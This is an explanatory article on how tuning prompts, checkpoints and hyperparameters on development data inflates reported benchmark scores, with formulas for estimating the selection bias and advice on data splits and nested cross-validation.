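# How tuning on development data inflates reported benchmark results

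## Why the best development score is too high

A benchmark is a fixed collection of cases with known answers that people use to measure how well an AI system does a task, such as answering exam questions, translating sentences or repairing faults in software. The score is usually the percentage of cases the system gets right, and readers want it to predict how the system will do on new cases. A company choosing a model to answer its customers' letters, for example, wants to know how well the model will answer future letters. The *true score* of a system is the average it would get over unlimited new cases from the same source. Nobody can observe it, so every published score is an estimate from a limited sample.

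Builders of such systems usually divide their labelled cases into three sets. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters on the *training set*. The builders use the *development set*, often called the validation set, to compare versions of the system as they work on it. They keep the *test set* out of every choice and use it to measure the finished system. *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) describes much the same division in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and adds that some projects have no training set. Someone who only writes instructions for a ready-made language model trains nothing, but still has versions to compare and a result to measure.

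A *candidate* is any version of the system that the builder could choose. It may be a prompt (the written instructions that the model receives), a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), a random seed, an agent program that lets the model act in several steps, or a choice of hyperparameters (settings that training does not change). *Tuning* means generating candidates and choosing among them by their scores on some data. Tuning is sensible and usually produces a better system, but the winning candidate's score on that data tends to be too high.

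### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose a builder tries twenty prompts for a language model on a development set of 200 cases, and every prompt has a true score of exactly 50%. Their development scores will still vary by chance, just as 200 coin tosses don't always give 100 heads. The standard deviation of each score is about 3.5 percentage points, or seven cases, so one prompt might solve 94 cases and another 108. If the twenty errors are independent, the best score will average about 56.6%, or roughly 113 cases (a later section gives the formula behind the extra 6.6 points). If the builder picks the prompt with that score, it will still solve 50% of new cases on average.

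Each of the twenty scores, taken alone, was an unbiased estimate of its prompt's true score. Picking the highest introduced bias, because the highest score tends to belong to a prompt that, by chance, scored above its true score on those 200 cases. *Selection bias* is the expected amount by which the chosen candidate's score on the data used to choose it exceeds its true score. It is also called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the goods.

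The general result comes from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates err with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With four options it averages 1.03 and with ten 1.54, according to the table that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If prompts with a true score of 50% are each tested on 200 cases, the best of three will look about 3 points too good on average, and the best of ten about 5.4. Going from ten prompts to twenty adds little more than another point, so trying only a few versions already introduces much of the bias.

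Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the direction of the bias doesn't depend on bell curves or on the options being equally good. The proof compares the winner, which has the highest estimate, with the best option, which has the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the winner's error must average zero or more.

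How far the best development score exceeds the true score depends on two things. The first is how much the candidates' true scores differ. The excess is largest when the candidates are equally good, because then luck alone decides which one wins. If three options lie one standard deviation apart, the best one wins 73% of the time, and the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, down from 0.85 for equal options. The 0.54 figure comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the 0.22 printed in the 2006 paper because of a simulation error. For prompts with true scores of 46.5%, 50% and 53.5%, the winner's development score would still be nearly 2 points too high on average.

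The inflation also depends on whether the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the errors are identical, that chance falls to 50% and there is no bias. Twenty prompts tested with one model on the same 200 cases have substantially correlated errors, because a case that is too hard for the model is likely to be hard under any prompt. The actual inflation in the example would therefore usually be below 6.6 points.

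Experiments with language models support this arithmetic. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies loops that generate several rewrites of a prompt and keep the one that scores best on a small selection set. In nine settings, with selection sets of 8 to 256 cases, the researchers compared the winning rewrite's apparent gain with its gain on cases not used for selection. The second gain was smaller, by about as much as a simple model of random scoring noise predicts.

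### Four numbers that papers report

A score of 56.6% can mean quite different things in two papers, depending on which cases produced it and what those cases had already been used for.

The winner's development score is biased upward, for the reason just given. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions. The retrospective question is which candidate looked best on the sample at hand. The operational question is what performance to expect if somebody reruns the same tuning and uses the result on fresh cases. The development score answers the retrospective question, but most readers of a paper want the answer to the operational one.

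**The winner's score on a test set used once** is unbiased for that system on that kind of case. In the example it averages 50%. Tuning on development data does not by itself bias a single later test, however many prompts the builder tried. The test cases had no part in the choice, so the winner's luck with them is as likely to be bad as good. Fleuret makes the same point in his teaching slides *Proper evaluation protocols*, where he says that tuning may overfit, but the final measurement stays sound if the tuning uses a separate validation set. An unbiased score still varies by chance, and on 200 test cases it will routinely be three or four points too high or too low. The *development-test gap* is the development score minus the test score of the same system, whatever the cause. When the test score is well below the development score, the cause is often, as here, that the development score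 was too high, although people usually assume that something went wrong at test time.

Besides inflating the development score, tuning can select a worse system. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, thought that machine learning researchers had paid this far too little attention. They drew a thousand samples of 64 cases each from an artificial problem for which they could calculate the true error. On each sample they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, a development score averaged over several divisions of the same data. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout, but the true error fell for some 30 to 40 steps and then slowly began to rise, because further tuning exploited quirks of the 64 cases. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025),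 in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large body of tuning results and found the effect more common than people had assumed, typically mild and occasionally severe. A single test on fresh cases still gives an unbiased estimate of such a system's performance, but the system is not as good as it could have been.

**A score on a test set that influenced choices** is biased again. Suppose the builder is unhappy with 50%, revises the prompt, reruns the same 200 test cases and keeps whichever version does better. After ten versions, if none is a real improvement and their errors are independent, the best will score about 55.4%. The test set has become a second development set. This is called *adaptive overfitting*, which means fitting a system to a particular test set by repeatedly using its scores, without training on its cases.

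Test data can make results look better even if it influences only the choice of hyperparameters. Cawley and Talbot examined a shortcut they had found in published studies, in which researchers choose the hyperparameters once, using all the available data, as a "preliminary study". They then repeatedly split the same data into training and test parts and report the average test error. Each training run excludes its own test cases, but those cases have already influenced the hyperparameters. Cawley and Talbot compared this shortcut with the proper procedure, which chooses the hyperparameters anew for each split without using the test part. The shortcut gave a lower error on all thirteen of their data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with only two hyperparameters to tune. The largest difference was on a breast cancer data set, where the shortcut gave an error of 26.28% instead of 27.47%.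 That difference is much larger than the roughly 0.2 points that separated three rival algorithms when Cawley and Talbot evaluated them properly on the same data set.

The bias need not cancel out when competing methods are tuned with the same flawed procedure. One common protocol tuned each method on the first five divisions of the data and used the median settings for the rest. This reused some test cases and gave steadier settings than a single round of tuning would. On a heart disease data set, the protocol overstated one method's performance by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. The difference in bias favored the first method by a statistically significant amount on five of the thirteen data sets.

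The best of several test scores is biased upward even if nobody tuned on the test set. Suppose five groups each build a system with a true score of 50% and test it once on 200 cases. If their errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 54.1%. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in public rankings of language models, where each model's own score is unbiased and the bias comes from sorting the models by score. It estimates that the top score is 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high across 14 benchmarks, and 0.90 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks.

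A single researcher can also produce many scores by repeating an experiment. Fleuret reports 100 runs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that differed only in the network's random starting weights. The worst run had an error of 1.3%, the median run 1.0% and the best 0.82%. A paper that reported only the best run would claim nearly a fifth fewer errors than the method typically makes. Some of that advantage may be real, since different starting weights produce different networks, but anyone who retrains the network should expect an error closer to 1.0%.

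So when a test score is too optimistic, the cause is reuse of the test set, selective reporting, or test cases unlike those the system meets in use, rather than hard tuning on the development set. (A later section covers such distribution shift, and contamination, where test cases have leaked into the training data.) Selective reporting includes more than dropping bad runs. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, points out that researchers also choose the data sets, the rival methods, the performance measure and the treatment of missing results, and can unintentionally make all these choices in ways that favor the results they hope for. She cites a 2021 comparison by Buchka and colleagues, in which most newly proposed methods did worse in later studies by other people than in the papers that introduced them. She cautions that the later researchers may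 have known the method less well, or applied it in settings for which its inventors never intended it.

### How test data entered development

Researchers in language processing used to try every version of a new model on the development set and run only the main comparison on the test set. According to van der Goot, neural networks changed this practice. They learn by passing over the training data many times and overfit if the passes go on too long, so researchers began scoring the network on the development set after every pass and keeping the network from the best-scoring pass. This is a form of tuning that happens in every training run, so each version's development score was already the best of many. Researchers noticed that comparisons of these scores had become unreliable, and some moved the comparisons to the test set.

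Van der Goot took 100 random papers from the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference in the field, and 100 from the 2020 meeting, and counted the new models run on test data in each. The count was below four in half of the 2010 papers but in only a quarter of the 2020 papers.

The lenient counting rules excluded baselines, repeated runs with different random seeds and results in appendices, and counted a figure with more than ten versions of a model as ten. However, the papers from 2010 more often used data sets made for a single study, where repeated testing does less harm to other researchers. The count also measures how many models were evaluated on the test data, not how many authors used those results to choose a model. An author who tests eight variants and reports all eight scores biases none of them, but a reader who remembers only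 the highest is left with a biased estimate.

Evaluating more models per paper also leaves other researchers with less use of the test set. If a test set can be used for only a limited number of evaluations before the field's designs begin to fit its peculiarities, the number of papers it can serve is that limit divided by the average number of models per paper. Doubling that average halves the number of papers, however large the limit is.

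## Estimating the inflation before looking at test data

A builder can estimate how far luck has raised the best development score without running anything on the test set. The builder can make a first estimate from the number of candidates and the number of development cases, then correct it using the candidates' existing case-by-case results.

### The best of several equally good candidates

Take one candidate with a true score of p, written as a fraction, and n development cases. The candidate gets each case right with probability p, so a single result has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard deviation of the score, usually called its standard error, is therefore

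σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 200, σ is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

Now suppose that K candidates have this same true score and independent errors. Unless n is small, the errors follow a bell curve closely, and the score of each candidate is p + σZ, where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one). Multiplying every draw by σ and adding p doesn't change their order, so the best score is p plus σ times the largest of the K draws. On average, then,

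inflation = c_K · σ,

where c_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The value for twenty, multiplied by 3.54 points, gives the 6.6 points in the example of the twenty prompts.

You can look up c_K in published tables or calculate it in a spreadsheet. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation that Blom published in 1960, c_K ≈ Φ⁻¹((K − α)/(K − 2α + 1)). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which most spreadsheets offer as NORM.S.INV. For twenty candidates, setting the constant α to 0.375 gives 1.87. McLatchie and Vehtari prefer 0.5 for safety, which gives 1.96. They tested the approximation with regression models that predicted no better than a simple baseline. Over 100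 simulated data sets for each K, the average lead of the best-looking model closely followed the formula.

The table gives the expected inflation in percentage points for equally good candidates with a true score of 50% and independent errors.

| Candidates (K) | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
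| 5 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

Each extra candidate adds less inflation than the one before. With 200 cases, going from ten candidates to a hundred adds 3.4 points, and the next 900 add 2.6. If a builder has tried twenty equally good prompts, a twenty-first of the same quality has one chance in 21 of scoring highest, and it will usually lead by only a little because very high scores are rare. A builder would need more than 500 candidates to double the inflation that ten produce.

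The expected inflation is at most σ√(2 ln K), where ln is the natural logarithm. This upper bound shows the same slow growth, and the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove it in a few lines. Let M be the largest of the K errors and s any positive number. Then e^(sM) is one of the positive terms e^(s·error), so it is no larger than their sum over all the candidates. For normal errors each term averages e^(s²σ²/2), so e^(sM) averages at most K·e^(s²σ²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upward, e raised to s times the average of M is no larger than the average of e^(sM). Taking logarithms and dividing by s shows that M averages at most (ln K)/s + sσ²/2. This is smallest at s = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K).

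The bound is loose when K is small. It gives 8.7 points for twenty prompts and 200 cases, where the correct figure is 6.6, and 1.67 standard errors for four candidates, where the correct figure is 1.03. It gets closer as K grows, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes it as nearly sharp for independent normal draws. Its advantage is that it needs few assumptions. The candidates don't have to be independent of each other. They don't have to be equally good either, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error. Nor do the errors have to be normally distributed, since Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, leads to the same result if σ takes its largest possible value, 0.5/√n. The expected inflation is therefore at most √(ln K/(2n)) for any K candidates that the builder fixed before scoring them on n independent cases.

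Inflation depends more on the number of cases, n, than on the number of candidates, but it falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Xu and colleagues prove that inflation in the top score on a public ranking follows the same rule if the leading models are equally good, however strongly the models' results are correlated. They estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks instead of 500 to reduce the leader's expected inflation to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

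### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The 6.6 points assume independent errors, but prompts that face the same cases make correlated ones. Suppose that the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ. Each error then has a common part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part doesn't affect which prompt wins, and it averages zero over the development sets that the builder might have drawn. Only the individual parts produce selection bias, so

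inflation = c_K · σ · √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation.

Builders rarely know ρ, but they can estimate the inflation by counting how often prompts disagree. Suppose that for two equally good prompts, one is right and the other wrong on a fraction d of the cases. The difference between their results then has variance d per case, or d/n when averaged over n cases. Each prompt's individual part contributes half of that variance, d/(2n), so the inflation is c_K · √(d/(2n)). At a true score of 50%, prompts with independent errors would disagree on half the cases, and the inflation is again 6.6 points. If they disagree on only 20% at that score, ρ is 0.6 and the inflation is 4.2 points.

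Agreement well above chance is normal. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that language models with similar overall accuracy do similarly on individual questions. Mania, Miller and colleagues found the same in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) for models built for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and for models produced by large hyperparameter searches. They proposed this similarity as one reason why popular benchmarks had remained useful after years of reuse.

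Rewrites of a single prompt can be even more alike. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the per-case difference in score between a rewritten prompt and the one it would replace had a variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2, which corresponds to a d of roughly 3% to 20%. The variance was about the same between two rewrites of the same prompt. Testing 20 such rewrites on 200 cases would inflate the best score by about 1.6 to 4.2 points.

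The inflation measured after real tuning is similar in size. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to tune prompts for eleven openly available models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Reporting the best shortlisted prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it overstated performance by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the method. Some of that excess may not be luck, because their reference value came from a softer rule that spreads the choice over several prompts.

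### How much of the lead is real

So far the candidates have all been equally good. Suppose instead that their true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If the errors are independent, the development scores have variance σ² + τ², and the winner leads the average candidate by c_K · √(σ² + τ²). On average, the real fraction of that lead equals the fraction of the variance that comes from true differences, τ²/(σ² + τ²). Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring. It splits the winner's lead into two parts:

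bias = c_K · σ²/√(σ² + τ²)

real gain = c_K · τ²/√(σ² + τ²)

In the earlier example of twenty prompts and 200 cases, with an average true score of 50% and a τ of 2 points, σ² is 12.5 and τ² is 4 in squared percentage points. The development scores therefore have a standard deviation of √16.5, or 4.06 points. Multiplying by 1.87 gives an apparent gain of 7.6 points over the average prompt, of which about 5.7 are luck and 1.8 are real (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The truly best prompt would be 3.7 points better than the average, so choosing by development score gains only about half as much as choosing the best prompt would.

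When both corrections apply, the builder replaces σ² with (1 − ρ)σ² in the two formulas. For twenty prompts and a τ of 2 points, this gives the following results.

| Development cases | Correlation of errors (ρ) | Apparent gain | Luck | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

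More accurate measurement reduces the apparent gain from tuning and increases the real gain. If two builders search equally hard over similar prompts, the one with the smaller development set will tend to report the larger improvement but end up with the worse prompt.

These are averages, and an individual search can do worse. In the first row of the table, the chosen prompt is worse than the average of the twenty about one time in six. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that in about 10% of hyperparameter tuning cases, the selected configuration had a higher true error than the default or the first one tried.

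To use the formulas, a builder has to estimate τ, usually by taking the variance of the candidates' development scores and subtracting the part that noise explains. If the twenty scores have a standard deviation of 4.1 points and σ is 3.5, the remainder is 16.8 − 12.5 = 4.3, and τ is its square root, about 2.1. But the variance of only twenty scores is uncertain by about a third, which here is more than 5, so these data could not distinguish a τ of 2 from a τ of zero. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) notes more generally that subtracting the bias from each top estimate would correct it, but that knowing the bias is unrealistic in practice. A cautious builder can set τ to zero and treat the whole expected lead as luck.

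*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested this kind of estimate on rewritten prompts. With 16 selection cases, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites remained on separate cases, depending on the model and task. When the researchers shrank the winners' leads using variances from the same 16 cases, the average came within 0.6 points of the average on separate cases. Without shrinking, it was off by 5.0 points. Estimates from single runs were much less reliable. Assuming that true scores follow a bell curve also caused some error. A few disastrous rewrites increased the spread of true scores without making the best rewrites any better, so the formula shrank the winner's lead too little.

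An older experiment shows how real differences limit the effect of a very long search. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned recurrent networks, then the main kind of language model, with an automatic tuner that needed about 1,500 trials for one of the networks. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. To check whether the tuner had merely picked lucky runs, they retrained the networks with the winning settings and new random seeds. The seeds and tiny differences in the order of arithmetic operations together changed perplexity by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and by 0.5 on the larger Wikitext-2. Runs with the same seed varied almost as much, because of the arithmetic alone.

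The winners' validation perplexity was only about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns, and Melis and colleagues concluded that the tuner had fitted the noise only to a limited degree. If 1,500 settings were all equally good, the best run would look about 3.4 standard deviations too good. The formula for the bias gives an excess of one standard deviation if the settings' true results varied about three times as much as the noise. This comparison is rough, since a tuner that concentrates on promising settings doesn't draw them at random.

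The experiment also used the same validation text for every rerun, so a setting that happened to suit that text would have kept its advantage. Melis and colleagues examined this separately by comparing validation and test perplexity. They found the gap between the two very stable, varying by 0.12 to 0.3, and judged a difference of 1.0 between two models tuned this way to be statistically robust.

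### Where the formulas break down

**Small counts** make the bell curve a poor approximation, especially when true scores are close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on the bell curve are usually far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred cases. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true score of 90% and the builder has ten cases. The first formula gives an inflation of 17.7 points, which would put the best score at nearly 108%. At least one prompt will almost certainly get all ten cases right, so the actual inflation is 10 points. If the builder estimates σ from the winner's perfect score, σ is zero and the formula gives an inflation of zero. The average score of all the candidates is a safer value for p. With very few cases, a builder can simulate the search with random right and wrong answers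 instead of using the formula.

**Sequential search** causes a deeper problem because it violates the derivation's assumption that the builder fixed all the candidates before scoring any of them. Suppose the 200 development cases are true-or-false questions and 100 prompts all guess at random. A typical prompt will score 2.8 points above or below 50%. The builder reverses the answers of every prompt that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 on each question. The combined system gets about 71% of the development questions right but still only 50% of new ones, so its score is inflated by 21 points. The best single prompt's score would be inflated by only 8.9 points, and the upper bound for 100 candidates is 10.7. Neither figure applies to the combined system, because the builder used the other candidates' scores to construct it.

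Most sequential searches exploit the development set far less efficiently. In one experiment in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, small Qwen language models rewrote their own prompts, producing four rewrites per round. After as many as 80 rewrites, the final prompt's score on the selection cases was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 cases and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. For 80 equally good, independent candidates with a true score of 50%, the formula gives an inflation of 30 points with 16 cases and 7.6 points with 256. The rewrites had correlated errors, and most of them after the first round made the prompt worse, so treating them as equally good, independent candidates overestimated the inflation.

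Reusing the cases also limited the search, because once a lucky prompt was in place, a rewrite had to beat its inflated score. With 16 cases, the measured improvement of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 implied by the model for fresh cases. These excesses still add up over a run. McLatchie and Vehtari warn of the same accumulation in stepwise regression, where the analyst adds one variable at a time and chooses each by its score on the same data.

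The estimate was too low for some tuning programs, such as GEPA, which improves a prompt by having a language model reflect on its failures. With 16 validation cases, GEPA appeared to improve a question-classification system by 38.8 points when the real improvement was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, an apparent improvement of 18.8 points was really 1.2. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the estimate. For MIPROv2, which searches among a fixed set of instructions, the estimate was too high on the question-classification task, at 9.0 points when the observed inflation was 5.5. A builder can use the formulas to judge whether a sequential search has inflated its score by roughly one point or ten, but not to correct the score precisely.

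Adopting a change only if it scores better can introduce bias even with one candidate. Suppose a new prompt is truly worse than the current one by one standard error of the measured difference. The measured difference is unbiased, but the builder adopts the new prompt only if that difference is positive, and in those cases it is too favorable by 1.53 standard errors on average. The first formula gives zero for K = 1 because it leaves out the decision whether to adopt the winner.

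**Random variation in the model's answers** also raises the inflation. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on a case in one run and fail in the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions drawn. If the builder collects one answer per case, σ already includes both. But prediction noise is separate for each candidate, which lowers ρ and raises the selection bias.

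Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 cases and a 10% chance of solving each of another 100. Two runs of the same prompt will give different results on about 18% of the cases. A builder who runs that prompt twenty times and keeps the best score will overstate its performance by about 4 points. Averaging the scores of five answers per case in every run would reduce this to about 1.8 points, but would not remove the luck that comes from the choice of cases.

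**Model judges**, language models that grade another model's answers, add a further source of error. Mistakes that vary at random from one grading to the next act like prediction noise, and repeated grading reduces their effect. Xu and colleagues note that their estimates for public rankings leave out variation from new answers and repeated judging, which needs a separate assessment. Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. If a judge favors long answers, for example, tuning will tend to select prompts that produce them, and those prompts will score just as well on fresh cases with the same judge. More cases won't reduce this inflation, and the formulas don't include it.

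## Dividing the data and recording the search

The formulas can only estimate the inflation. To measure it, a builder needs cases that played no part in the search, and must set them aside before the search begins. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the unit to split by, such as the single case, the source document, the topic or the language.
2. Decide how many units go to training, development and testing.
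3. If there are enough cases, divide the development data into a part that guides the search and a part that picks the final candidate.
4. Run the search and log every candidate.
5. Pick the final candidate and freeze it, together with its settings, its software and the version of any model it calls.
6. Score it on the test set once.

### Choosing what to split

The simplest method is to shuffle the cases and assign them at random, which works well if they are unrelated. Often, though, several cases come from the same document, customer or software project, and a random split puts related cases on both sides. Van der Goot criticizes two studies that reshuffled standard language data sets this way. Sentences from the same document very probably ended up in both the training and the test data, which makes scores unrealistically high. In his own experiments he kept the sentences in their original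 order, which is often chronological, and took the evaluation data from the end.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues also argue in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits* that random splits give overly optimistic estimates. They tried deliberately difficult splits too, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even the hardest splits often underestimated the error on new samples from the same domain, so a careful split reduces this optimism but doesn't remove it.

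A sensible rule is to split the data by whatever will be new when people use the system. If the company that answers letters expects to hear mostly from new customers, each customer's letters should all go into the same set.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) followed this rule by topic. They used GEPA, the optimizer that has a language model reflect on failures, to rewrite the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. Several questions could concern the same article, so they grouped the questions by article and assigned whole groups. The test set had 500 questions on 254 topics, and the training and development sets each had 24 questions on 12 topics. GEPA used the agent's failures on the training questions to revise the prompts and compared prompts on the development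 questions.

The score runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer's score depends on how well the citations support the report. The winning prompt raised the score by 0.079 on the test topics. Lumer and colleagues also wrote 96 new questions on the 12 training topics, where the gain was 0.112. Splitting the data by question would have allowed the same topics to appear in both training and test sets, which might have made the improvement look about 40% larger. The evidence for this is weak because, with only 96 questions, a difference of 0.033 could easily be due to chance.

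Related cases also give less information than the same number of unrelated ones, because they tend to succeed or fail together. With two questions per topic, 24 questions give as much information as 12 to 24 independent ones. When questions on the same topic behave very similarly, 12 is the better value for n in the inflation formulas.

### How many cases each set needs

The size of the development set limits how small a difference the builder can detect. For two candidates that disagree on a fraction d of the cases, the measured difference has a standard error of about √(d/n), so a true lead of δ equals two standard errors when

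n = 4d/δ².

When two candidates disagree on 20% of cases and the better one has a true lead of 5 points, it will score higher about 98% of the time on a set of 320 cases. If the true lead is 2 points, the same reliability takes 2,000 cases. A builder willing to pick the worse candidate about one time in six needs only a quarter as many cases.

Many searches compare candidates whose differences are far too small for the development set to detect. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained 100,000 copies of the same network on each of seven text-labelling tasks, changing only the random seed. The rank correlation between a copy's development and test scores was between −0.02 and 0.42, so a high development score was poor evidence of a high test score.

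They then treated the copies as if they came from two different methods. From each "method" they took 50 copies, kept the one with the best development score, and compared the two winners on the test set. They repeated this 1,000 times per task. Although the methods were identical, a standard significance test found a difference in 9% to 29% of the comparisons, depending on the task, where 5% would be expected. The test itself was sound, since one trained network could really be better than the other, but it would be a mistake to credit the method with an advantage that came from the seed. Reimers and Gurevych recommend training each method many times and comparing the distributions of scores.

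When development scores predict test scores this poorly, a larger development set will help more than more seeds. On the one task where Reimers and Gurevych varied the number of copies, the rate of false differences stopped falling after about 40 to 50 copies. But copies of one network differ very little in quality, so these low correlations don't mean that the development sets couldn't tell a good method from a bad one.

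The test set must be large enough to support the claim the builder wants to make. At a true score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points with 200 cases and 3 points with a little over 1,000. Comparing the system with a baseline on the same cases usually requires fewer cases, because the formula with d applies again.

### A fourth set, and the hidden cost of a development set

Van der Goot proposed a fourth set, the *tune split*, to remove the bias from picking each network's checkpoint on the development set. The researcher uses the tune split to pick a checkpoint within each training run, the development set to compare versions, and the test set to confirm the result. For the final run, the researcher can add the tune split to the training data and pick the checkpoint on the development set.

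He tested the idea on parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, using data in nine languages. With one parser, the tune split led to different hyperparameters in all nine languages, and with another, in six of them. None of the differences in test score was statistically significant, but the tune split left a development set on which a researcher could compare versions and study their errors without that bias.

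In a later blog post, van der Goot explained why he had grown frustrated with using a fourth set. It takes data from the other three, the final system has to be trained again, and every existing data set has to be split again. He now prefers to treat the number of passes over the training data as an ordinary hyperparameter. He tunes it once and then always keeps the last checkpoint, which avoids selecting a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

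The same separation helps in any long search. Suppose a builder tries 100 prompts, each with a true score of 50%, on one set of 200 cases and then runs the best five on another 200. If the errors are independent, the top score on the first set will be about 8.9 points too high, and the top score on the second will be about 4.1 points too high. The second score still isn't a test score, because the builder used it to choose among the five. It would be unbiased only if a single prompt had gone forward.

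A development set can also make a method look better than it is without biasing the test score. Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, studied methods for languages with very little labelled data. Researchers had simulated this scarcity by cutting the training set to as few as 100 examples, but often kept the development set at its original size and used it to decide when to stop training. Someone who really had so few examples would need most of them for training.

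Kann and colleagues trained each model once and saved two checkpoints. One was the best on the language's own development set. They chose the other by averaging the best stopping points in other languages, so it used no development data from the language itself. On morphological inflection, the task of producing the right form of a word, the first checkpoint had higher test accuracy in 72 of 103 languages and lower in 23. Its average advantage was 1.4 percentage points. In Azeri the advantage was 18 points (64% versus 46%).

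Both figures are fair measurements of the saved models, but a reader who takes 64% as the result of training on 100 examples is misled, because the method also needed a labelled development set. A paper on learning from few examples should therefore count the development cases among the examples its method used. The benefit of choosing a checkpoint with a development set varied by task. It was smaller, at 0.7 points, for modernizing the spelling of old texts. For transliteration, which converts names from one script to another, the checkpoint chosen without a development set was better by half a point.

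### Nested cross-validation

Suppose a builder has 200 labelled cases and wants to choose among twenty settings of a small classifier. A separate test set may be too small to be useful. Ordinary cross-validation uses every case for evaluation in turn, but the best setting's average score is still inflated if the builder used that score to choose it. Varma and Simon (2006) examined a remedy, nested cross-validation, which puts one cross-validation inside another. The builder uses the inner one to choose a setting and the outer one to measure performance on cases left out of that choice.

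1. Divide the 200 cases into five outer parts of 40.
2. Set one outer part aside and divide the other 160 cases into four inner parts of 40.
3. Train each of the twenty settings on three inner parts and score it on the fourth. Do this four times, so that each inner part serves once for scoring, and average the four scores.
4. Retrain the setting with the best average on all 160 cases, and score it on the 40 cases set aside.
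5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer parts, and average the five outer scores.
6. To build the system for actual use, choose a setting by ordinary cross-validation on all 200 cases and train it on all of them.

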